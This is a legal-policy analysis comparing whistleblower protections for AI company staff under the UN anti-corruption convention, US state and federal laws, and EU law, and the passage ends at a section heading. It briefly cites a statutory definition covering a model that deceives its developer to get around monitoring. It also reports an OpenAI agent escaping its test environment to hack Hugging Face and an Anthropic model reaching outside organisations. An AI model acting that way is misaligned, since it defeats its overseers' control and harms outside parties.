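A more modest resolution could deal with corruption that undermines AI safety. At Doha, the parties adopted Resolution 11/9 on corruption as it relates to crimes that affect the environment. According to the UNCAC Coalition, the resolution's commitments include whistleblower reporting. A similar text on AI could ask states to protect people who report the bribery of model testers, auditors or regulators. That would help the engineer who reports the bribe, but not one who reports the false filing or the lawful release.

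Even this might be hard to negotiate. The parties had already removed most of the language on safe and trustworthy AI from another Doha resolution. The UNCAC Coalition describes the talks as difficult and writes that the conference seemed about to hold its first vote on a resolution, though the parties eventually adopted all the resolutions by consensus. A few objectors can weaken a text considerably when states want consensus.

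Resolutions may be more useful for commissioning guidance. Resolution 10/8 asked UNODC for a study of good practices. UNODC presented the study in June 2025 and used it to build the toolkit, which it launched in Doha that December. The resolution was confined to corruption, but within two years it had led to a model clause that covers threats to safety.

There is also a precedent for guidance aimed at one industry, UNODC's health-care guide. UNODC begins it with Article 33 but tells organisations not to limit reports to corruption. It gives the example of an employee who fails to sterilise surgical instruments, which is probably not corrupt but endangers patients and staff. It also recommends that confidentiality clauses not apply to reportable wrongdoing. The British and American governments paid for the guide, and both could fund a similar one for AI developers.

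An AI company could adopt such a policy even in a country with no whistleblower law. But the company could usually rewrite the policy, and an employee may find it hard to enforce. UNODC had a strong anti-corruption reason to write about health care. It cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world lost $415 billion of its $5.7 trillion health spending to fraud and abuse. UNODC would need some evidence of corruption in AI testing to justify giving AI companies the same attention.

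### An amendment to the convention

Article 69 allows any party to propose an amendment. The Conference must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the proposal. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it, so it would not automatically apply to all of the convention's many parties.

Unlike a resolution, an amendment could extend Article 33 to reports of serious dangers and replace "shall consider" with "shall". But a duty to protect people who report unsafe AI would fit oddly in this treaty, because its purposes under Article 1 are to fight corruption, support international cooperation against it, and promote integrity in public affairs. Governments could object on that ground without opposing protection for AI whistleblowers. Reopening Article 33 would also let other governments propose narrowing it.

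Many states still struggle to implement Article 33. Resolution 10/8 notes that the article is among the areas where UNODC has received the most recommendations and requests for technical assistance during the peer reviews. Governments that have not yet managed to protect people who report bribery are unlikely to make protecting people who report AI safety concerns their next priority.

### A clause in an AI treaty

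A treaty about AI would be a more natural place for a duty to protect people who report dangers. The most obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the US signed it on the first day. It has articles on transparency, accountability, remedies and risk management, but none on this duty.

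With some exceptions, the Framework Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. Companies often discover dangers at that stage, when a warning would be most useful. A new whistleblower clause might therefore need a wider scope than the rest of the treaty.

A clause in an AI treaty would bind the states that joined, but if it copied Article 33's wording, they would only have to consider protecting people who report. Negotiators would also have to persuade the countries with the leading AI companies to ratify, and no AI treaty has nearly as many members as the anti-corruption convention. National law is the only realistic route for an engineer who needs protection in the next year or two.

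### How similar are corruption and AI danger?

Article 33 could still be a model for a new law if the reasons for protecting people who report corruption also apply to people who report dangerous AI. One such reason is that the authorities often depend on insiders for information. Both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret, and a company may want to hide a bad test result.

The fraud figures support this, though less strongly than people sometimes suggest. UNODC cites a 2014 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covering 1,483 cases in more than 100 countries, in which tip-offs exposed over 40% of cases. Employees provided nearly half of the tip-offs, so they exposed roughly one case in five. In surveys by the accounting firm PwC, tip-offs and whistleblowing brought to light 31% of frauds in 2005 and 23% in both 2011 and 2014. Many of the non-employee tip-offs came from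 outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Such outsiders usually cannot examine an unreleased AI model, so AI regulators would probably depend on employees more than fraud investigators do.

Corruption and dangerous AI can also harm people who had no say. UNODC cites badly designed infrastructure and outdated medical supplies as examples for corruption, and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would likewise affect strangers. A company's wish for secrecy deserves less weight when other people bear the risk.

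The convention's membership is another advantage. China, the EU, the UK and the US have all joined, so diplomats could start from wording on protecting people who report wrongdoing that all four have already accepted. But that wording applies only to reports of corruption, and it only requires parties to consider protection. Governments that agree bribery is wrong may not agree on which AI models are too dangerous to release.

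The biggest difference is that corruption is a crime, while a dangerous release may be lawful. The legislature has already decided that bribery is wrong, but an engineer who reports a lawful release is relying on her own judgment against her employer's. This would be a strong objection to letting her block the release, but it is a much weaker one to letting her inform a public authority. The authority can disagree with her report and do nothing, and the company loses only the power to punish her for sending it.

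Lawmakers could try to avoid relying on the employee's judgment by protecting her only if the company had broken its own safety policy. In their feedback to a state advisory group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), Bullock and Arnold strongly advise against this. A company with strict policies would face more protected reports than one with none, so the law would discourage strict policies. Bullock and Arnold prefer a test based on how serious and how likely the danger is.

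The harm from AI is also often still in the future, whereas a bribe has usually already happened and may have left a bank record. The difference is not absolute, since Article 15 covers an offer that the official turned down, and a railway worker who reports a cracked rail is also predicting an accident. The harder problem is that engineers know much more about how rails fail than about what people will do with a new AI model.

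As a result, two competent engineers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. A reasonable belief test allows for this because it does not require most experts to share the belief. But the authority must still decide which warnings to act on. A threshold of seriousness would help, though what counts as serious depends on the workplace. UNODC writes that someone who reports a colleague for taking home an office pen does not merit whistleblower protection, but in a hospital "office supplies" might include dangerous medicines. UNODC also wants staff to raise reasonable concerns early, without waiting for proof, so the threshold cannot require certainty.

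A well-founded warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. The convention requires states to have anti-corruption bodies, so people who report corruption under Article 33 should have a suitable authority to report to. There may be no equivalent for AI. Bullock and Arnold suggest that handling reports properly may be even more important than protecting the people who make them. They expect that officials might underuse or ignore critical information without a clear procedure, and they recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI reports.

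Secure handling is especially important because a report about AI may itself be dangerous. Unlike a bank record that proves a bribe, a test record that proves a model can help make a biological weapon might contain some of the instructions. LawAI warns that a law protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to replicate them. Article 33 has an advantage here because it covers only reports to competent authorities. The engineer could give a secure public office the full test record, including details that she should not give a newspaper. But an anti-corruption agency would be a poor choice to receive it, because its staff are used to reading invoices.

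## Which US laws protect AI company employees who report a danger?

An employee's protection depends mainly on which state she works in, because no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. California protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but only some AI company staff who report a danger that breaks no law. New York and Illinois protect employees in every industry who report either. LawAI finds that most employees who work on the most advanced models are in California, so that state's rules affect the most people.

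The engineer's three reports are a useful test of each law. They concern the bribe to a government tester, the false filing with a regulator, and the lawful release of a model that could help a user attack a power grid.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. The protection applies even if making such reports is part of her job, which is important for safety testers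 because companies pay them to find faults.

The section would protect the engineer if she reported the bribe or the false filing, but not if she reported the lawful release. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for university staff, also lists unsafe working conditions as a protected subject, but only in connection with employees' safety or health. That would cover a report about a blocked fire exit at an AI company's office, but not one about a model that endangers people outside the company.

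Section 1102.5 also leaves out contractors. This gap is significant because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. But a contractor who relied on winning that argument would be taking a considerable risk.

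An employee whom no statute covers may still have a claim under the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. Courts typically forbid an employer to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and they often protect reports that improve public safety. An employee needs to know whether she is protected before she reports, but according to LawAI, even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply this rule to a particular set of facts.

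### SB 53: who and what it covers

California filled part of the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. There are probably more now, but companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee elsewhere may be unsure whether the law applies to her employer.

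SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", whom it defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
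- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

It is unclear how many employees this definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security helps to address the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. The institute thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. The definition almost certainly excludes a billing engineer who finds an alarming test result in a shared folder.

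A covered employee can report two things. One is a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken any law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must meet all of these conditions:

1. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage would exceed $1 billion.
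2. The harm would come from a single incident.
3. The model would cause it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity.

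The engineer's report about the power grid would probably fail this test because a user would be directing the attack, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the cyberattack clause as excluding attacks that a human tells the model to carry out, however large. Bullock and Arnold's example might also fail. Its hypothetical evaluators expect cyberattacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion, so the tester would need to show that a failure of critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Biological weapons are different because the weapons clause covers a model that helps a human user.

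Ordinary product harms also fall outside the definition. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. A danger to children who use a chatbot does not normally fit any of the three routes to catastrophe, so a California employee who wanted to report one would have to find a law the company had broken.

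The threshold may also discourage people whose reports would qualify. The Institute for Law & AI calls it unprecedented and notes that, read literally, it excludes a risk of 49 deaths. An engineer can often tell that a safeguard is weak, but she can rarely estimate how many people would die if it failed. She does not have to prove the figure, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but she still has to risk her job on her estimate.

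SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law. The transparency rules apply only to frontier models, but a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk from any of her company's foundation models, including smaller ones.

### SB 53: where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

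The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own reports of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a legal violation to the office, because it is a government agency, but SB 53 does not protect her if she warns it about a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General may pass her report on to the office or to other agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. But the institute finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

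Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. These requirements improve on Article 33, which does not clearly cover internal reports.

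However, anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. The institute expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is one. An honest employee with thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

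### Did the final version of SB 53 protect too few people?

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The earlier version that LawAI analysed supports the complaint about eligibility, because it would have protected contractors as well as employees.

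The early version, however, set a higher threshold for harm, at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and covered only one kind of breach, a false or misleading statement about how the company managed critical risks. The enacted law lowered the figure to 50 and covers any breach of its transparency rules. The legislature therefore expanded what people could report but allowed fewer people to report it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

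The main reply to the critics is that other staff still have section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves that section, including the right of employees who are not "covered" to report violations of SB 53 itself. This is worth a good deal, because SB 53 created several new legal duties for companies to violate. Any employee, including the billing engineer, can now report that her company:

- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
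- did not report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- did not publish the required transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model; or
- did not follow its own published safety framework, if it is a large frontier developer.

The first of these could help the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example. If her company's false public statements about its tests concerned a catastrophic risk, they would now violate SB 53, and she could report them whatever her job title.

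But the reply answers only part of the criticism, because it helps with violations, not lawful dangers, and does nothing for contractors. It also makes the protection of most staff depend partly on what the company has promised. If a framework commits the company to delay any model that fails a certain test, an employee can report a release that ignores the result. Without that commitment, she may have no violation to report. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, as Bullock and Arnold warned. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring each large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, but the company chooses how strict to be.

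### New York

New York's general law is broader than California's on almost every point. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees in any industry, as well as independent contractors who are individuals with no employees of their own. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* contains the section's full text.

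These people can report anything that they reasonably believe either breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Section 740 sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit how the danger must arise. All three of the engineer's reports would qualify, although she would need enough evidence to show that the danger from the release was specific. The section also protects employees who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it, so the engineer could decline to sign off on the release.

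She can report to a supervisor or to a public body. The definition of a public body includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators, prosecutors and the police, so she is unlikely to choose the wrong office. But before she goes to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step in five situations:

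- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the problem.
- The problem could endanger the welfare of a minor.
- She reasonably believes that someone would come to physical harm if she told the supervisor.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

An AI safety tester would often fit the last exception, since her manager has usually seen the test results and approved the release anyway. But she would have to decide for herself whether it applied, and the company could later argue that it should have been given more time. California has no such requirement.

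New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally included a section that protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, also lists the absence of whistleblower protections among the main differences between the amended act and California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

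The loss to employees in New York is limited, because section 740 already covers reports of both violations and dangers. The RAISE Act will also widen what they can report in practice. For example, it requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so an employee who believes that her company missed the deadline will be reporting a violation of the law. New York did give up a provision that mentioned AI explicitly. LawAI argues that such provisions are valuable in themselves, because people are more likely to come forward when they have heard of a law that clearly applies to them.

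### Illinois

Illinois has a general law that covers reports of danger and, from 1 January 2027, will also have one written for AI. Its Whistleblower Act protects employees in any industry who report a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to a supervisor, senior officer or board member. The act also covers some reports to a supervisor at another organisation that has a contract with their employer, which could help someone at an outside testing firm who raises a concern with the AI company that hired it.

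The Illinois act requires a "good faith belief". Since "good faith" here describes the employee's belief and not their motive, the phrase most naturally means that the employee must honestly think the danger is real. This avoids most of the trouble with "good faith" in Article 33.

Illinois's new law, SB 315, closely follows California's SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a covered employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to much the same recipients as in California, and also to the state agency that administers the act. Large developers must set up the same kind of anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors.

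The new section adds little for an employee who wants to tell the authorities about a danger that breaks no law, because the general act already protects her even if she is not a covered employee and the danger is not catastrophic. SB 315 also amends the general act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. This clause does not specify who may receive the disclosure, unlike the general act's protections for reports of other violations and dangers. No court has yet decided how far the clause extends.

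SB 315 may also help whistleblowers indirectly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An employee will then be able to report that her company did not have the required audit.

| Law | Who can report | Lawful dangers | Permitted recipients | Required belief |
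|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | No | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only catastrophic risks | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisors, and public bodies (usually after a supervisor) | Reasonable belief |
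| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Yes, if substantial and specific | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Good faith |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only catastrophic risks | As in SB 53, plus the state agency in charge | Reasonable cause |

### Why federal law leaves a gap

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries and subjects, but none is about AI. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railway workers, including those who report hazardous conditions. The Food Safety Modernization Act protects food company employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it concerns complaints about workplace safety. An AI engineer who reports a dangerous model therefore lacks the federal protection that a railway engineer has when reporting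 a dangerous signal.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it extends to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It could protect a federal scientist who tested a company's model and found it dangerous, but not a company engineer who found the same fault.

Two other federal laws cover private-sector employees, but they concern securities, such as shares and bonds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and it also applies to privately held companies. That is one reason the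 OpenAI employees who objected to their exit agreements in 2024 had their lawyers write to the SEC.

These laws protect an employee who reports an AI danger only if the report also concerns fraud or securities law. For example, if a company tells investors that its model passed a safety test it actually failed, an employee who reports this may have federal protection, because the false claim may have led investors to pay more for the shares. If the company releases the model without saying anything false, an employee who reports the danger has no federal protection.

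### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. The statement had not yet taken effect, so the filing alone did little to protect the company's staff. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to start trading before Thanksgiving and ahead of OpenAI. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, reported that the shares began trading on Nasdaq in November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion.

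Now that Anthropic is a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley protects its employees, as it already did staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta. A public company must also publish regular reports and describe the main risks to its business, and an employee who has seen internal test results may be able to tell that one of those descriptions is misleading. Sarbanes-Oxley protects her if she reports this to her manager, whereas Dodd-Frank protects her only if she goes to the SEC.

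But the listing does not make a dangerous model a securities violation. Candid warnings to investors may even make a report harder to bring under these laws. If a company warns in its prospectus that its models could help criminals attack infrastructure, an employee who reports that danger is not exposing a deception. The engineer's report about the lawful release would gain no protection from the listing. Her report of the false filing would be protected only if she reasonably believed that the falsehood was also part of a fraud, for instance because the company had repeated it to shareholders.

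### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most complete federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House of Representatives has a companion bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is much wider in scope than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it would apply to employers in general, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. However, its definition of AI excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

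A person could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law in connection with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology; or
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee would only need to reasonably believe that the problem was one of these. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with it. She would not have to tell the company first.

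The bill's central requirement, the danger test, does not define "substantial" or "specific", but the words suggest that the harm must be serious and that the employee must be able to describe how it could happen. The engineer could meet both requirements because she knows which model is dangerous, how a user could trick it and what the user could attack. A colleague who feared only that AI in general might one day become uncontrollable would probably fail the test, and Bullock and Arnold agree that the bill would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. This limit seems reasonable for reports to a regulator, who needs something to investigate, but it might not protect a researcher who has early evidence that a model is deceptive and no clear idea of what it might do.

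The word "failure" could also limit the bill's protection. The bill would protect a report that the company has not responded appropriately to a danger, rather than a report of the danger itself. If a tester found a fault one morning and called a regulator that afternoon, her company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. Her reasonable belief might still protect her, for example if the company had ignored similar faults before. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York and Illinois do.

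Congress had not enacted any such protection by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand the proposals before it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in Congress

Protections could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, through Senate amendment 6115. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, which attracts sponsors whose own bills have stalled. But an amendment becomes law only if it is in the final text that both chambers approve, and negotiators often drop provisions that have little to do with defence. The Great American AI Act, which is a draft, and a leaked bill written by Anthropic would protect employees only if Congress enacted them.

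The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a broader bill on advanced AI, reportedly contains no whistleblower protection. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

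Such a duty would help some employees even if the bill never mentioned them. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal statutes, so any new federal safety rule adds to what a California employee can report. If the law required companies to keep their AI agents inside a secure test system, an engineer who saw agents getting out could report a violation without arguing that the danger was catastrophic. Contractors in California would still have no protection, and neither would employees in states with weak whistleblower laws.

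### What preemption would do to the state laws

A federal AI law could also remove protection by preempting, or overriding, state laws. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump also signed Executive Order 14365, which, according to Davis Polk, includes potential lawsuits against states over the most burdensome of these laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's and New York's AI laws stand until Congress or the courts act.

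The effect of a federal preemption clause would depend on its wording. A clause that displaced state laws on the safety of advanced AI would threaten SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. General whistleblower laws would be more likely to survive because they are not specific to AI companies, though a very broad clause might still raise doubts about using them for reports on AI.

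Employees in California would lose the most if SB 53 were no longer in force. Safety staff there would lose their statutory protection for reporting a catastrophic but lawful danger. Other employees would lose some protection too, because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations and there would be fewer rules to violate. A colleague in New York could still report the danger under section 740.

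Congress could avoid this by exempting whistleblower laws from preemption or by passing federal protection at the same time. Combining preemption with federal protection is politically possible, since Representative Jay Obernolte co-sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and also led an earlier attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to Bullock and Arnold. If Congress put both into one law, the federal test would protect a California engineer more widely than SB 53 does now. If it passed preemption alone, her employer could fire her for a report that SB 53 now protects.

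## What protection do EU and UK law give?

The European Union requires its member states to do what Article 33 only asks them to consider. The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires them to prohibit "any form of retaliation" against people who report breaches of EU law. The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where an older law also protects people who report a danger to health or safety, even when nobody has broken a rule.

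A directive requires governments to pass their own laws, so an employee in Paris or Berlin relies on the French or German statute. The deadline for these statutes was 17 December 2021. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for whistleblowers written in mid-2025, report that every member state had adopted one by then. But they cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several countries needed to improve the range of subjects covered and the protection against retaliation.

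### Who can report, and what they must believe

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, in the public or private sector. They include employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and former staff, as well as job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The Directive would protect a freelance red-teamer, whom both of California's laws leave out.

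The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and anyone at work who helps the reporter make it. Article 33 mentions none of these people. The Directive is narrower in one respect, because it applies the treaty's term "reporting person" only to someone who learned of the breach through work, rather than to any member of the public.

A reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. Her motive does not matter. She can report a reasonable suspicion, and she can report a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely" to happen. People who knowingly report false information face penalties.

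The coverage requirement allows for reasonable mistakes about the law, which matters because few AI engineers are lawyers. An engineer who reasonably thinks that an EU rule applies to her company's model keeps her protection even if a court later decides that the rule does not apply.

The Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. It also restricts the use of NDAs and trade secret claims against people who report concerns, and usually requires the employer to justify any harm it did to them.

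### Internal reports, external reports and public disclosure

| Route | When a person can use it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report, through the employer's own channel | At any time. Private companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel | Acknowledge the report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months after that |
| External report, to a competent authority | At any time, with or without an internal report first | Acknowledge the report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
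| Public disclosure, for example to the press | Only under the conditions below | Nothing |

Governments must encourage a reporter to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach and she sees no risk of retaliation. But she can go straight to an authority without losing protection, which New York's section 740 allows only in certain situations. If she picks the wrong authority, it must pass her report securely to the right one and tell her so.

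She can make a public disclosure if any of these is true:

- She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

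The deadlines are long for a fast-moving industry. A company could release a model, and users could misuse it, before the three months are up. An employee who learns on Monday that a dangerous model will go on sale on Friday would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger if she wanted to go public. The feedback itself need only explain what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why.

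### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive covers breaches of EU law only in listed subjects, such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection. The EU wrote the list before it had a law on AI. Article 87 of the AI Act fills this gap by applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*).

The protection began on 2 August 2026, the date the Commission gave in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The European Union changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026, but the amendments did not change Article 87 or its starting date. They postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, staff have fewer infringements to report. The amendments did not delay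 the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

Before August 2026, an employee who reported an infringement of the AI Act had no automatic protection from retaliation, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explained in January 2026. Koivula and Koch point out that she might have been protected if the same conduct also broke older EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, data protection or information security. Otherwise she depended on the recipient of her report keeping her name confidential. People who reported before August may still be exposed, because protection under the Directive depends on what a reporter had reasonable grounds to believe when she made the report.

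National law could also delay protection. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but the Directive works through national statutes, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act to those statutes.

### Which AI dangers are breaches of EU law?

The Directive does not cover dangers that involve no breach of EU law, and California's section 1102.5 has a similar limit. The AI Act narrows this gap by making some dangerous conduct a breach. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate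 cybersecurity.

EU law would treat the engineer's three reports very differently from Article 33. Her report of the false filing would qualify for protection if the regulator was enforcing the AI Act, since giving that regulator incorrect information can lead to a fine. Her report about the model that could help attack a power grid might qualify too. No law forbade the release in the original example, but a company that offered such a model in the EU without reducing the risk could well be breaching Article 55 of the Act. Even if the company had complied with the Act's wording, she could argue that it had defeated the Act's purpose, which is also a breach under the Directive.

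The bribe is the one report that Article 33 clearly covers, but it is the hardest to bring under the Directive, because bribery is not among the Directive's ten listed subjects. The engineer would have to connect it to a listed subject, for instance by arguing that the company paid the tester in order to evade the AI Act. Her national law may be wider, because the Directive allows member states to protect other kinds of report.

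The biggest gap in protection comes before a model's release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reports a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model.

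This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. But legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents.

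An employee who sees a similar escape today therefore cannot be sure that she is reporting a breach. The reasonable grounds standard should help her, because it is hard to call her belief about the law unreasonable when experts disagree. If a court later ruled that the Act excludes these tests, an employee who reported one after that would be in a much weaker position.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

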